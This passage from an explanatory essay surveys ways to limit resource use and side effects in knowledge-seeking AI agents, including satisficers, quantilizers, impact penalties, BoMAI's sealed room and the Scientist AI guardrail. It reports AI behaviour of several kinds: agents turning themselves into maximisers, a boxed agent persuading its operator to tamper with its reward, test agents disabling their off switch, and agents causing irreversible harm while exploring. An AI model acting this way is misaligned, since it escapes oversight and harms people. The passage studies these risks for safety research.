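The measure also doesn't depend on how the agent meets its target. An agent that far exceeds the target and uses the whole budget has a shortfall of zero, and so does an agent that barely meets the target with half the budget.

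Zhang and colleagues prove that if the arms' rewards change even once, at an unknown time, the total shortfall generally has to grow with the logarithm of the running time. It roughly doubles when the agent runs for a million steps instead of a thousand. This is likely because any good arm will sometimes have a streak of bad luck. An agent that restarted its search after every streak would restart very often over a long time, so it has to wait for stronger evidence, and it loses reward while it waits. The shortfall doesn't have to grow this way if some arm is always good enough and no good arm ever turns bad.

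### The least an agent needs to know

A tolerance also determines how much the agent has to learn. In information theory, the rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits that somebody must send for the receiver to reconstruct a message with no more than a given average error. Russo and Van Roy adapt it to decisions:

R(D) = the smallest mutual information between the agent's choice and the true environment, among all ways of choosing whose average loss is at most D

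For example, a homeowner needs a fitting for a pipe that is equally likely to be copper or lead. The right fitting is worth 100, so a homeowner who chooses the wrong one a tenth of the time loses 10 on average.

| Average loss the owner will accept | Fewest nats needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.637 |
| 5 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.368 |
| 25 | 0.131 |
| 50 | 0 |

One test with 90% accuracy provides exactly 0.368 nats and leaves an average loss of 10, so the owner can use all of that information. A second test would add 0.146 nats that this owner doesn't need.

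The saving is much larger when there are many options. Identifying the best of a million equally promising arms takes 13.8 nats of information, and this grows as arms are added. Identifying the first arm within 0.05 of the best takes at most about 3.97 nats, even with infinitely many arms.

But limiting the nats an agent learns isn't the same as limiting the resources it uses. Russo and Van Roy point out that in communication every bit takes the same resources to send, while an exploring agent may need many more resources to learn some bits than others, as it does for the later nats about the Gaussian quantity.

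### An agent that chooses its own target

Finding a good target by hand takes a designer who already understands the problem. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent work out its own target at every step. It looks for a way of choosing arms that minimises

information needed + β × average squared loss

The designer sets only β, which determines how much a loss matters compared with a unit of information. At each step, the agent generates 64 environments that fit its evidence so far. For each environment, it starts with equal probabilities for all arms, then repeatedly shifts probability towards arms that lose little there and arms that have high average probability across all 64. An arm that does fairly well in most of the environments can therefore replace many different best arms, so the agent doesn't need to find out which environment it is in. Finally,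 the agent picks one of the environments at random and draws an arm using that environment's probabilities.

In experiments with up to 250 arms, a very small β made the agent choose almost at random, and a very large one made it behave like Thompson sampling. With some values in between, the agent settled on a good arm in fewer steps than it would have needed to find the best one. With others, it found the best arm faster than Thompson sampling did. When Arumugam and Van Roy let β change as the agent learned, the agent found the best arm markedly faster in problems with yes-or-no rewards, but only slightly faster in those with Gaussian noise.

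They also prove that, even though the target keeps changing, the total information the agent gains about its successive targets can't exceed, on average, what it would have needed at the start to identify the best arm. For 250 equally promising arms, that limit is 5.52 nats.

This method still requires someone to decide how much to weigh knowledge against the effort of learning it, and β sets that weight. In the pipe example, if a wrong fitting counts as a loss of 1, a β of 2.2 produces a target that is wrong 10% of the time, and a β of 4.6 produces one that is wrong 1% of the time. The target limits only how much these agents learn, so they never stop pulling arms to earn reward.

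### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

The agents in these bandit problems can only choose arms. An agent that can write programs or alter itself has more ways to reach a satisfactory result, and some of them use a lot of resources.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that one easy way for a satisficer to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximiser. His example is a satisficer that wants the expected number of paperclips to reach nine, and is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, so it will do at least as well as a satisficer would, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to succeed.

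A reader gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse to get 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so she would expect 9.

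Another reader answered that Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it. Armstrong accepted the example but concluded instead that such an agent would often behave like a maximiser without rewriting itself.

An agent could also leave itself unchanged and build a maximiser to do the work. For example, an agent that has to become 99% sure what a pipe is made of might write a program that collects as much evidence about the pipe as it can. The program would keep collecting evidence even after the agent was 99% sure and had met its goal.

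The argument shows that building a maximiser is one satisfactory plan, but not that a satisficer would choose it. If four ordinary tests also reach the target, the satisficer has no reason to prefer building a maximiser. Perhaps the more basic problem is that it has no reason to avoid building one either. The agent's goal doesn't rank options above the threshold, so running four tests would satisfy it just as well as taking over a laboratory and running four million. Its choice between them would depend on details of its design that nobody chose for that purpose.

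### Caps, bands and tie-breakers

Several readers replied that the trouble comes from how Armstrong defines a satisficer. An agent that judges plans only by the expected number of paperclips would accept a 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 of them, because the expected number is ten. If designers instead count at most nine paperclips and have the agent maximise the expected count, it will reject that gamble and make nine. Armstrong replied that this agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. It has no use for a tenth paperclip except as a spare, but it will still try to make as sure as possible that it has nine.

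One reader suggested giving the agent a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips was between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This doubly bounded satisficer has a reason not to become a maximiser, because a maximiser would soon push the expected number above 11.

The band does rule out one class of immoderate plans, but it still allows a plan with an even chance of making 20 paperclips or none, because the average is ten. A band on knowledge would also give an agent a reason to avoid evidence. An agent that has to finish between 99% and 99.9% sure that the pipe is copper would have a reason not to read a conclusive laboratory report, since the report would make it too certain.

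Designers could instead add a rule for choosing among satisfactory plans, most obviously to take the one that uses the fewest resources. For a fixed test, this leads to a stopping rule like Wald's. An agent that follows the fewest-resources rule wouldn't build a maximiser unless doing so used fewer resources than running the tests. But like a budget, the rule covers only the resources the designers listed.

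### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that doesn't need such a list. The "quantilizer", described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people would take in the same situation. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

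Taylor proved that the expected harm from a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most ten times that from the ordinary distribution, because narrowing the choice to a tenth of the distribution makes any particular action at most ten times as likely. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. The proof assumes that harm is never negative, but the designers don't have to know what the harms are. If one human research plan in a million would wreck a laboratory, a top-10% quantilizer would choose such a plan at most one time in 100,000, even if nobody had thought of that danger.

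The limit is looser for resources that make experiments more informative. Suppose nine in ten ordinary plans take 10 hours of laboratory time and the rest take 410, so the average is 50. If the longer plans are also the most informative, the quantilizer will always choose one of them and use 8.2 times the average. But it won't use 10,000 hours, because no ordinary plan does.

Quantilizers are also a partial answer to Armstrong's argument. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but MIRI notes that it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer will rarely hand a task to a maximiser if people would rarely do so.

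Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in settings where ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games. The factor of ten applies to each choice, so it can multiply over a series of choices. If a disaster takes six steps in a row and people take each step a tenth of the time, only one series in a million leads to it. A quantilizer that ranks those steps highest might take all six every time. Letting it choose a complete plan once is safer because the factor stays at ten.

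In research, the agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of ordinary distribution. A collection of past experiments by human scientists would keep the agent's resource use modest, but it would leave out experiments that nobody has thought of yet.

### How much checking certainty takes

An agent may keep working even after it has achieved its goal, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting the paperclips it has made. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes the danger that such an agent would turn most available resources into infrastructure for checking.

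How much infrastructure this takes depends on how fast doubt shrinks. Suppose each check is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent starts at even odds. Every reading multiplies or divides the odds by four, so with a lead of k readings the confidence is

1 / (1 + (0.2/0.8)^k)

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula and another for the average number of readings needed to reach a given lead.

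| Lead | Confidence | Chance of error | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 in 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 1 in 17 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 1 in 257 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 1 in a million | 16.7 |
| 20 | 99.9999999999% | 1 in a trillion | 33.3 |

An agent therefore needs few independent checks to become almost certain. To reduce its chance of error to one in 10^30, it needs a lead of 50, which takes about 83 checks. An agent that only wants to be right still has no reason to stop there. But at a lead of ten, perfect certainty would add only a millionth of the value of fully achieving its goal, so a tiny competing aim or penalty is enough to stop it.

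Meyerson and colleagues used this rule to keep language models from making mistakes in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The version with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move ruins the solution. For each move, their system asked a small model repeatedly until one answer led by three votes, and the system made every move correctly. The model's individual answers were wrong about one time in a thousand. If those errors were independent, a lead of two would leave about one wrong move in the whole puzzle, while a lead of three would leave one in about a thousand puzzles.

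The errors weren't quite independent, though. If they had been, the model's first two answers should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. That happened much more often, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Asking the same model again worked well for random slips but poorly for moves that the model tended to get wrong.

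### Doubt about the test itself

Repeating a test can't remove doubt that applies to every reading at once. Suppose the pipe test is 80% accurate, but there is a 1% chance that the instrument is faulty and reads "copper" 80% of the time whatever the metal. A faulty instrument on a lead pipe produces the same pattern of readings as a working one on a copper pipe. Four more "copper" readings than "lead" readings now give 98.6% confidence that the pipe is copper, instead of 99.6%. Ten more give 99.01%, and the confidence never rises above that, even after a billion readings.

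Sometimes further agreement even lowers confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied police line-ups, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a group. They used figures from experiments in which 48% of witnesses failed to identify the real culprit, and estimated that 13% would pick an innocent suspect. They then assumed that a few line-ups were biased, and that in these 90% of witnesses would choose the suspect, whether or not the suspect was guilty.

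If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect initially has a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can make the police 95% sure of guilt. Witnesses make enough mistakes that a long run of agreement is unlikely in a fair line-up, so the longer the run, the more likely it is that the line-up is biased. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues note that under ancient Jewish law, a court that unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime had to acquit.

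An agent needs a different instrument to get past such a ceiling. Suppose a second instrument for testing the pipe also has a 1% chance of the same fault, independently of the first. With enough readings from both, the agent can become 99.99% sure. A third such instrument would raise that to 99.9999%, since each one cuts the remaining doubt by a factor of about 100.

This makes Bostrom's worry more serious than the table of low-resource checks suggests. An agent that maximises its certainty won't gain much by repeating one check forever, but it has a reason to build new kinds of instruments, and to keep them from sharing parts, suppliers or software that could fail together. It may also doubt its own memory or reasoning, and therefore its reading of every instrument, so it might want separate computers or other agents to check its work. These instruments and computers are the infrastructure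 Bostrom had in mind.

### Stopping at a threshold

The alternative is an agent that stops as soon as its confidence reaches a set level. With a test that is right 80% of the time and a threshold of 99%, it runs 6.6 tests on average. An agent that maximises its probability of being right behaves identically until that threshold is reached, then keeps testing indefinitely. Designers therefore could not tell from early behaviour which of the two they had built.

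The threshold has to be lower than the confidence the instruments allow. If the agent knows that its only device has a 1% chance of being faulty, it can never become 99.9% sure with that device. With a threshold of 99.9%, it would keep testing forever or look for another device, just as the maximiser does. An agent that overlooked the possible fault would stop after a lead of five. Making an agent more aware of its own possible errors can therefore increase the resources it wants. A limit on tests and instruments would stop both agents.

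The agent's behaviour also depends on whether the threshold is part of a rule or part of a goal. Under the rule "test until you are 99% sure, then stop", the agent has no reason to care whether it ever reaches 99%. If its goal is to become 99% sure, it has a reason to make success as likely as possible, for instance by collecting spare instruments in case one breaks. The agent is then a maximiser again, because it maximises the probability of reaching the threshold.

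Requiring the agent to stay above the threshold doesn't help. Armstrong points out that a satisficer that must never fall below its target would blind itself or switch itself off to keep out new information. An agent that had to stay 99% sure about the pipe would also have a reason to avoid new readings, since they might lower its confidence.

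## Limiting what experiments do to the world

A limit on tests or instruments doesn't stop an agent from doing great damage with a single test. Suppose the agent that wants to know whether a pipe is copper or lead may run only one test. It can use the instrument that is right nine times in ten, or it can saw through the pipe and look at the metal. Sawing takes a minute and yields the full 0.693 nats instead of 0.368, but it floods the house. An agent that values only knowledge will saw through the pipe, and a tight budget gives it more reason to, because with plenty of tests it could reach near certainty by repeating the harmless one.

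Designers could forbid all interventions, but then the agent could never learn some facts.

### What observation cannot show

Suppose a river is high on half of all days, and a gate upstream is open on half of all days. On nine days in ten, either the river is high and the gate is open, or the river is low and the gate is shut. Opening the gate may raise the river, or the staff may open the gate because they see that the river is high.

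Both hypotheses predict an open gate and a high river on 45% of days, a shut gate and a low river on another 45%, and each mismatch on 5%. Recording the gate and the river each day therefore has an EIG of zero, and an agent that does nothing else will never change its odds on the two hypotheses.

If the agent opens the gate itself, on a day it picks at random, the staff's reaction to the river no longer matters.

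| What the agent does | Chance of a high river if the gate raises it | Chance of a high river if the staff react to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sees that the gate is open | 90% | 90% |
| Opens the gate on a random day | 90% | 50% |

If the agent starts at even odds on whether the gate raises the river, opening the gate once has an EIG of 0.102 nats, and roughly a dozen such trials would make it 99% sure. Each trial takes one turn of a wheel, so a penalty on using money, energy or computing time would hardly discourage the agent. But if the gate does raise the river, the water could drown anybody working on the riverbed.

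More observation sometimes removes the need to intervene. For example, the agent could record whether the gate opens before or after the river rises. But considering more hypotheses can increase the need. If rain might both raise the river and prompt the staff to open the gate, then opening the gate can't show whether the staff are responding to the rain or to the river. The agent would also have to change the river's level and see whether the staff reacted.

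### An agent that eventually tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that a large class of agents can't learn which interventions are harmful before doing any lasting damage.

Their theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could still obtain from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a pit meets this standard if it does as well as any agent could in the pit.

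The theorem is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Cohen, Catt and Hutter also assume that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption.

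1. Suppose the agent tries some plan in a recurring situation only a limited number of times, say 50.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until somebody tries the plan for the 51st time, and then gives maximal reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent has to do well in it too.
3. The agent never makes the 51st attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way. In the second environment it keeps missing the maximal reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal after all.
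4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often, in every situation that keeps recurring.
5. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing an event, the chance of avoiding it is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. It tends to zero.

The title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent incapacitated, since a real-world agent that can't find any way to destroy itself has lost a great deal of ability. But the event could also be the extinction of a species or the collapse of a dam. Such an agent will eventually cause any irreversible harm it can still cause, even if every experiment so far has suggested that the harmful act has no benefit. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes.

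Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other. That is reasonable for a video game that restarts, but it means assuming that every action can be undone.

The theorem covers Inq, the agent whose exploration fades because it has only finite information to gain, so fading exploration does not rule out eventual disaster. A slightly weaker version covers agents, such as BayesExp, that come close to the best reward only on average over time.

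The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. An example shows why it isn't. An agent can choose an action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or one that gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's. If the second action still gives nothing at step 100, the agent estimates only about a 1% chance that it ever will. Trying it again would mean giving up 0.5 now for a 1% chance of gaining about 5, so the agent never does. It may miss the larger reward, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world.

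These results are about agents that seek reward, so they don't apply directly to a pure knowledge seeker. KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps, but only those its model predicts, and only for the sake of its own learning. If draining a lake would teach it more than studying the living lake, its goal favours draining the lake.

### Letting a person explore

An agent could leave exploration to a mentor who already knows what is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested this with an agent called Mentee in a grid of 100 cells. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it earned more reward than the mentor and more than three agents that explored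 for themselves until they fell into traps.

Mentee relies mostly on its mentor's knowledge to explore safely, so its exploration is only as safe as the mentor. It may still fall into a trap when it pursues reward on its own.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a mentor with physical confinement. Their agent, BoMAI (short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in episodes of limited length. At the start of each episode it calculates the EIG of letting the mentor choose every action until the episode ends. It hands over control with probability

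p = the smaller of 1 and η × EIG

where the designers choose the constant η. If η is 1 and the mentor's episode promises 0.2 nats, the mentor takes over with a probability of 20%. Otherwise BoMAI takes the actions that it expects to earn the most reward in that episode.

#### The Limited Exploration Theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. The proof is the same as for Inq, except that it uses episodes instead of single steps. BoMAI's expected information gain in each episode is at least p²/η, and it has only a finite amount to learn.

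Like Inq, BoMAI needs a prior with finite entropy and a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, but for BoMAI both conditions apply to the mentor's behaviour as well as to the environment. BoMAI could meet the second condition by considering every computable possibility, but this would require far more computation than any real computer could perform.

The number of explorations can still be infinite, as it can for Inq. For example, if p is 1/i^0.6 in episode i, the theorem holds, but the mentor takes over about 630 times in the first million episodes and about 1,600 times in the first ten million. Each copy of BoMAI would need a mentor less and less often, so many copies could share one. Cohen and colleagues add that the designers can dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, if they accept losing the guarantee that it will keep improving.

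#### The sealed room

BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI can only print text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of zero. By the time BoMAI's text could affect anything outside the room, all the rewards it is designed to maximize are settled, so it has nothing to gain from acquiring money or laboratories.

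This works only if BoMAI believes that nothing after the episode can affect its reward. Suppose it thinks its reward might be the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the episode. Past experience can't rule this out if nobody has ever altered the memory. BoMAI would then have a reason to persuade the operator to tamper with the computer later.

Cohen and colleagues respond by assigning a lower starting probability to hypotheses that use more memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which outside events influence the current rewards needs more memory than the truth, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually relies only on harmless hypotheses tends to 1 as the memory penalty increases. Their evidence for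 the assumption is modest. Among programs that scored above the median on a public set of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

The guarantee concerns BoMAI's eventual behaviour, not its first episodes. It also doesn't make BoMAI's advice safe to follow. BoMAI is rewarded for proposals that convince the operator, so the operator could still leave the room with a convincing but mistaken proposal and open the wrong gate.

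The room also restricts what BoMAI can find out. During an episode, even the mentor can only exchange text with the operator, so someone else has to carry out any experiment on a river between episodes. BoMAI's information-seeking is modest partly because learning isn't its goal, and expected information gain (EIG) determines only how often it defers to the mentor.

### Charging for changes to the environment

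Designers can also let the agent act but subtract a penalty for the changes it makes. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein write the general form as

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. They recommend a bounded u, because otherwise the agent might accept a huge impact in return for a huge success.

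#### Counting the states an agent puts out of reach

The difficulty is to measure impact without listing everything that could go wrong. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) is how easily the agent could get from state x to state s. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The baseline is the state the designers use for comparison.

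Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either whole or broken, so there are 1,024 possible states. While every vase is whole, the agent can reach every state. Once it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the 512 states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second vase adds 0.25, and breaking all ten brings the total to 0.999.

An older measure depends only on whether the agent could restore the baseline exactly, so breaking even one vase brings the maximum penalty of 1. After that, the agent has no reason to spare the other nine. Relative reachability does better, but each further vase still adds only half as much penalty as the one before. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could correct this if someone knew the right weights.

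#### Choosing a baseline

They tested three baselines in small simulated grids.

| Baseline | What the agent's world is compared with | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent earned a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to be smashed |
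| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither |

The first failure happened because eating the sushi would have changed the world irreversibly, even though the agent wasn't responsible. The second happened because the vase would have broken without the agent, so an unbroken vase counted as an impact.

Stepwise inaction avoids both failures, but the comparison must also include later effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, its fall is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen later if the agent did nothing more. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If a self-driving car did nothing on a winding road, it would crash, so the car wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

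#### Penalising gains as well as losses

Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces the list of states with a list of other goals the agent might have had. It penalises an action for making those goals easier or harder to achieve. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that such an agent has an incentive not to amass power or improve itself, since either would make many goals easier.

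Relative reachability has no such effect, because it counts only losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising every change also discourages improvements that people want.

#### Tests in larger worlds

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to large worlds based on the Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to simple rules. Preserving the agent's ability to achieve just one randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects, with a modest loss of performance.

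*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports less encouraging results for a penalty based on how far the world had moved from its initial state. The penalty almost always made the agent worse at its task. In a region where new patterns kept appearing by themselves, it also made the agent more destructive, because destroying those patterns brought the world closer to its initial state. On one task, even a mild penalty almost completely prevented the agent from finding the exit, without making it safer.

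These measures are hard to use outside a simulation. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that they require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which an agent on the open internet can't do fully. The size of an impact is also a poor guide to its harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that one chemical reaction may produce toxic waste and another harmless waste.

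A more direct method is to penalise a specific harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents asked each other for favours, some of which could damage an absent team's work. With a penalty for harming that team, the share of these risky favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer of them, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less. Much of the harm remained even though the designers had told the agents exactly what to avoid.

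Someone also has to set the size of the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting it while the agent runs, with a guaranteed bound on how often the agent violates its limits. This is useful for small harms but weak protection against irreversible ones, because a violation rate of 1% allows ten irreversible harms in 1,000 experiments.

#### Why informative experiments have an impact

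An impact penalty conflicts with some kinds of learning. Suppose the agent learns nothing by watching, as with the river and the gate, because every hypothesis predicts the same observations. If an intervention changed nothing under any hypothesis, the predictions would still be the same, and its EIG would be zero. An informative intervention must therefore change something under at least one hypothesis.

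The change an experiment makes may be brief or harmless. Relative reachability, in its simplest form, doesn't penalise anything the agent can undo, so an agent can switch a lamp on and off without penalty to find out what the switch controls. The conflict between experimenting and limiting side effects is greatest for experiments that use up what they study, such as crash tests.

Suppose the agent's objective is EIG − β × d, and sawing through the pipe puts half of all states out of reach. Sawing is then worth 0.693 − 0.5β nats, so the agent prefers the harmless instrument if β is above 0.65. If it has no other instrument, β must exceed 1.39 to stop it from sawing. But d can never exceed 1, so the penalty can never exceed β. With β set to 2, the agent would run an experiment that yields 2.203 nats, like the first measurement of the Gaussian quantity, whatever the experiment destroyed, unless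 the damage would also reduce its later learning. Armstrong and Levinstein's bounded u is meant to prevent this problem.

A penalty for gains can even penalize learning. One test of the pipe raises the homeowner's expected value from 50 to 90. If the agent calculated attainable utility from its own beliefs and its list of goals included "help the homeowner", it would count the test as a large impact, even though the test changed nothing in the house.

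A more basic difficulty is that the agent has to predict what an experiment will do to calculate the penalty, but it often wants to run the experiment because it doesn't know. The agents that Krakovna and colleagues tested could look up the result of doing nothing in a perfect simulator. They learned the effects of their own actions over 9,000 practice episodes, in which they at first moved at random and could break things freely. The penalty kept them from doing damage once they had learned what causes it. An agent in the real world has to do its first experiments without that practice.

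### Proposing experiments without running them

Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI separates choosing an experiment from carrying it out. It is meant to explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. LawZero, the organisation developing it, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act). LawZero aims to build a system with a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

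*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that would do research by keeping a probability for each of many theories that might explain the data. A neural network called the experiment generator would propose experiments at random, with those that offer more information gain more likely to be proposed. People would run or simulate the experiments, add the results to the data, and repeat the process.

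Calculating the information gain of every possible experiment would take too long, so a second network learns to estimate it from imaginary results:

1. The current generator proposes an experiment.
2. The Scientist AI picks a relevant theory at random, according to how probable it is.
3. It imagines a result of the experiment, assuming that the theory is true.
4. It compares the result's probability under that theory with its overall probability, which gives one sample of the information gain for the second network to learn from.

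Choosing experiments at random is less extreme than always taking the most informative one, but it doesn't rule out dangerous ones. Suppose 100 harmless experiments are each expected to yield 0.3 nats, one dangerous experiment is expected to yield 0.6, and the generator chooses in proportion to expected yield. It has about a 2% chance of proposing the dangerous experiment in each round, and an 86% chance of proposing it at least once in 100 rounds.

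Safety therefore depends on a guardrail. Another copy of the Scientist AI estimates the probability that an experiment would cause harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and rejects the experiment if that probability is too high. In the river example, an honest guardrail would estimate an even chance that opening the gate raises the water, and would reject the experiment while anyone was on the riverbed. The researchers could then clear the riverbed first or install a rain gauge.

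#### Why such a system might stay modest

A knowledge seeker like KL-KSA is rewarded for what it learns, so it gains from anything that brings in more data. The Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, and its training objective would depend only on how well it explained that data, so it would gain nothing from a larger laboratory. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make a long secret plan hard to carry out.

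The generator scores each experiment only by what that experiment would reveal, whereas KL-KSA plans ahead. Buying equipment for future experiments therefore wouldn't raise a proposal's score. This protection weakens if designers let the generator propose whole research programmes, because one that begins by building a laboratory may well score highest.

#### Does the whole loop act like an agent?

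The system proposes an experiment, people run it, and the result shapes the next experiment it proposes. If people run whatever the system proposes, the loop as a whole chooses actions for what they will reveal, as a knowledge-seeking agent does. The 2025 proposal says that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query would turn it into an agent. It also acknowledges that even a system that only answers questions influences the world through the people who use its answers.

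Bengio and colleagues reply with several precautions. The guardrail checks each experiment, and people decide whether to run it. Designers can exclude experiments that tamper with the source of the information, and can ask the system to reason about an imaginary world that its answers don't affect. These measures make the loop safer, but it may still be an agent. Much depends on whether people exercise judgement. A scientist who rejects half the proposals restrains the loop, but there is no such restraint when an automated laboratory runs thousands of experiments a day without review.

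*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from results in computational complexity that an AI guardrail can't be relied on to filter out every harmful output of another AI system. It also says it is unclear why a Scientist AI's experiments need a second system to check them if the Scientist AI is as trustworthy as its designers hope. This second point is weaker, because even an honest generator chooses experiments for how informative they are, not how safe they are, so they still need to be checked for harm.

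#### The 2026 safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument about the predictor, the part of the system that makes predictions. It requires the predictor's training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nobody may reward or select a version of the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Later observations can enter the data only for a new training run.

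They call a predictor dangerous if it would cause a specified harm with too high a probability even behind the guardrail. Such a predictor would usually have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

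These figures are invented, because nobody has measured C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because coordinated errors are rare, and that C is small because training never rewards the predictor for causing the harm. The result depends on both arguments. Bengio and colleagues also haven't specified a complete algorithm for preparing the data, a step that has to separate facts from what people have merely claimed. Their long-term plan to train the system from scratch is another obstacle. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that such approaches depart significantly from how developers build today's leading models.

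The proof covers patterns of error that look deliberate, but not ordinary mistakes. If the data contain no hint that an experiment is dangerous, even a perfect predictor will approve it. The proof also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor or groups of interacting predictors, so it doesn't settle whether the research loop is safe.

Consequence-invariance rules out one way the loop could train the system to seek resources. If developers kept whichever version had led to the most discoveries, they would be selecting it for its effects on the world, and they might keep a version that steered them towards larger experiments. Consequence-invariance requires them to choose between versions using only the fixed data, even when one has clearly been more useful in the laboratory.

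## How limits on spending have failed in deployed agents

Developers already run agents that spend real money. Most are language models that carry out tasks by writing text, running programs and calling other services. Their failures show how caps, prices and stopping rules work when ordinary programmers build them. These agents do what a user asks, and none maximises information gain, so their failures aren't evidence of whether an agent that wants knowledge would try to escape its limits. But if a limit fails when the agent isn't trying to get round it, we shouldn't expect it to hold against an agent that is.

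### A catalogue of overruns

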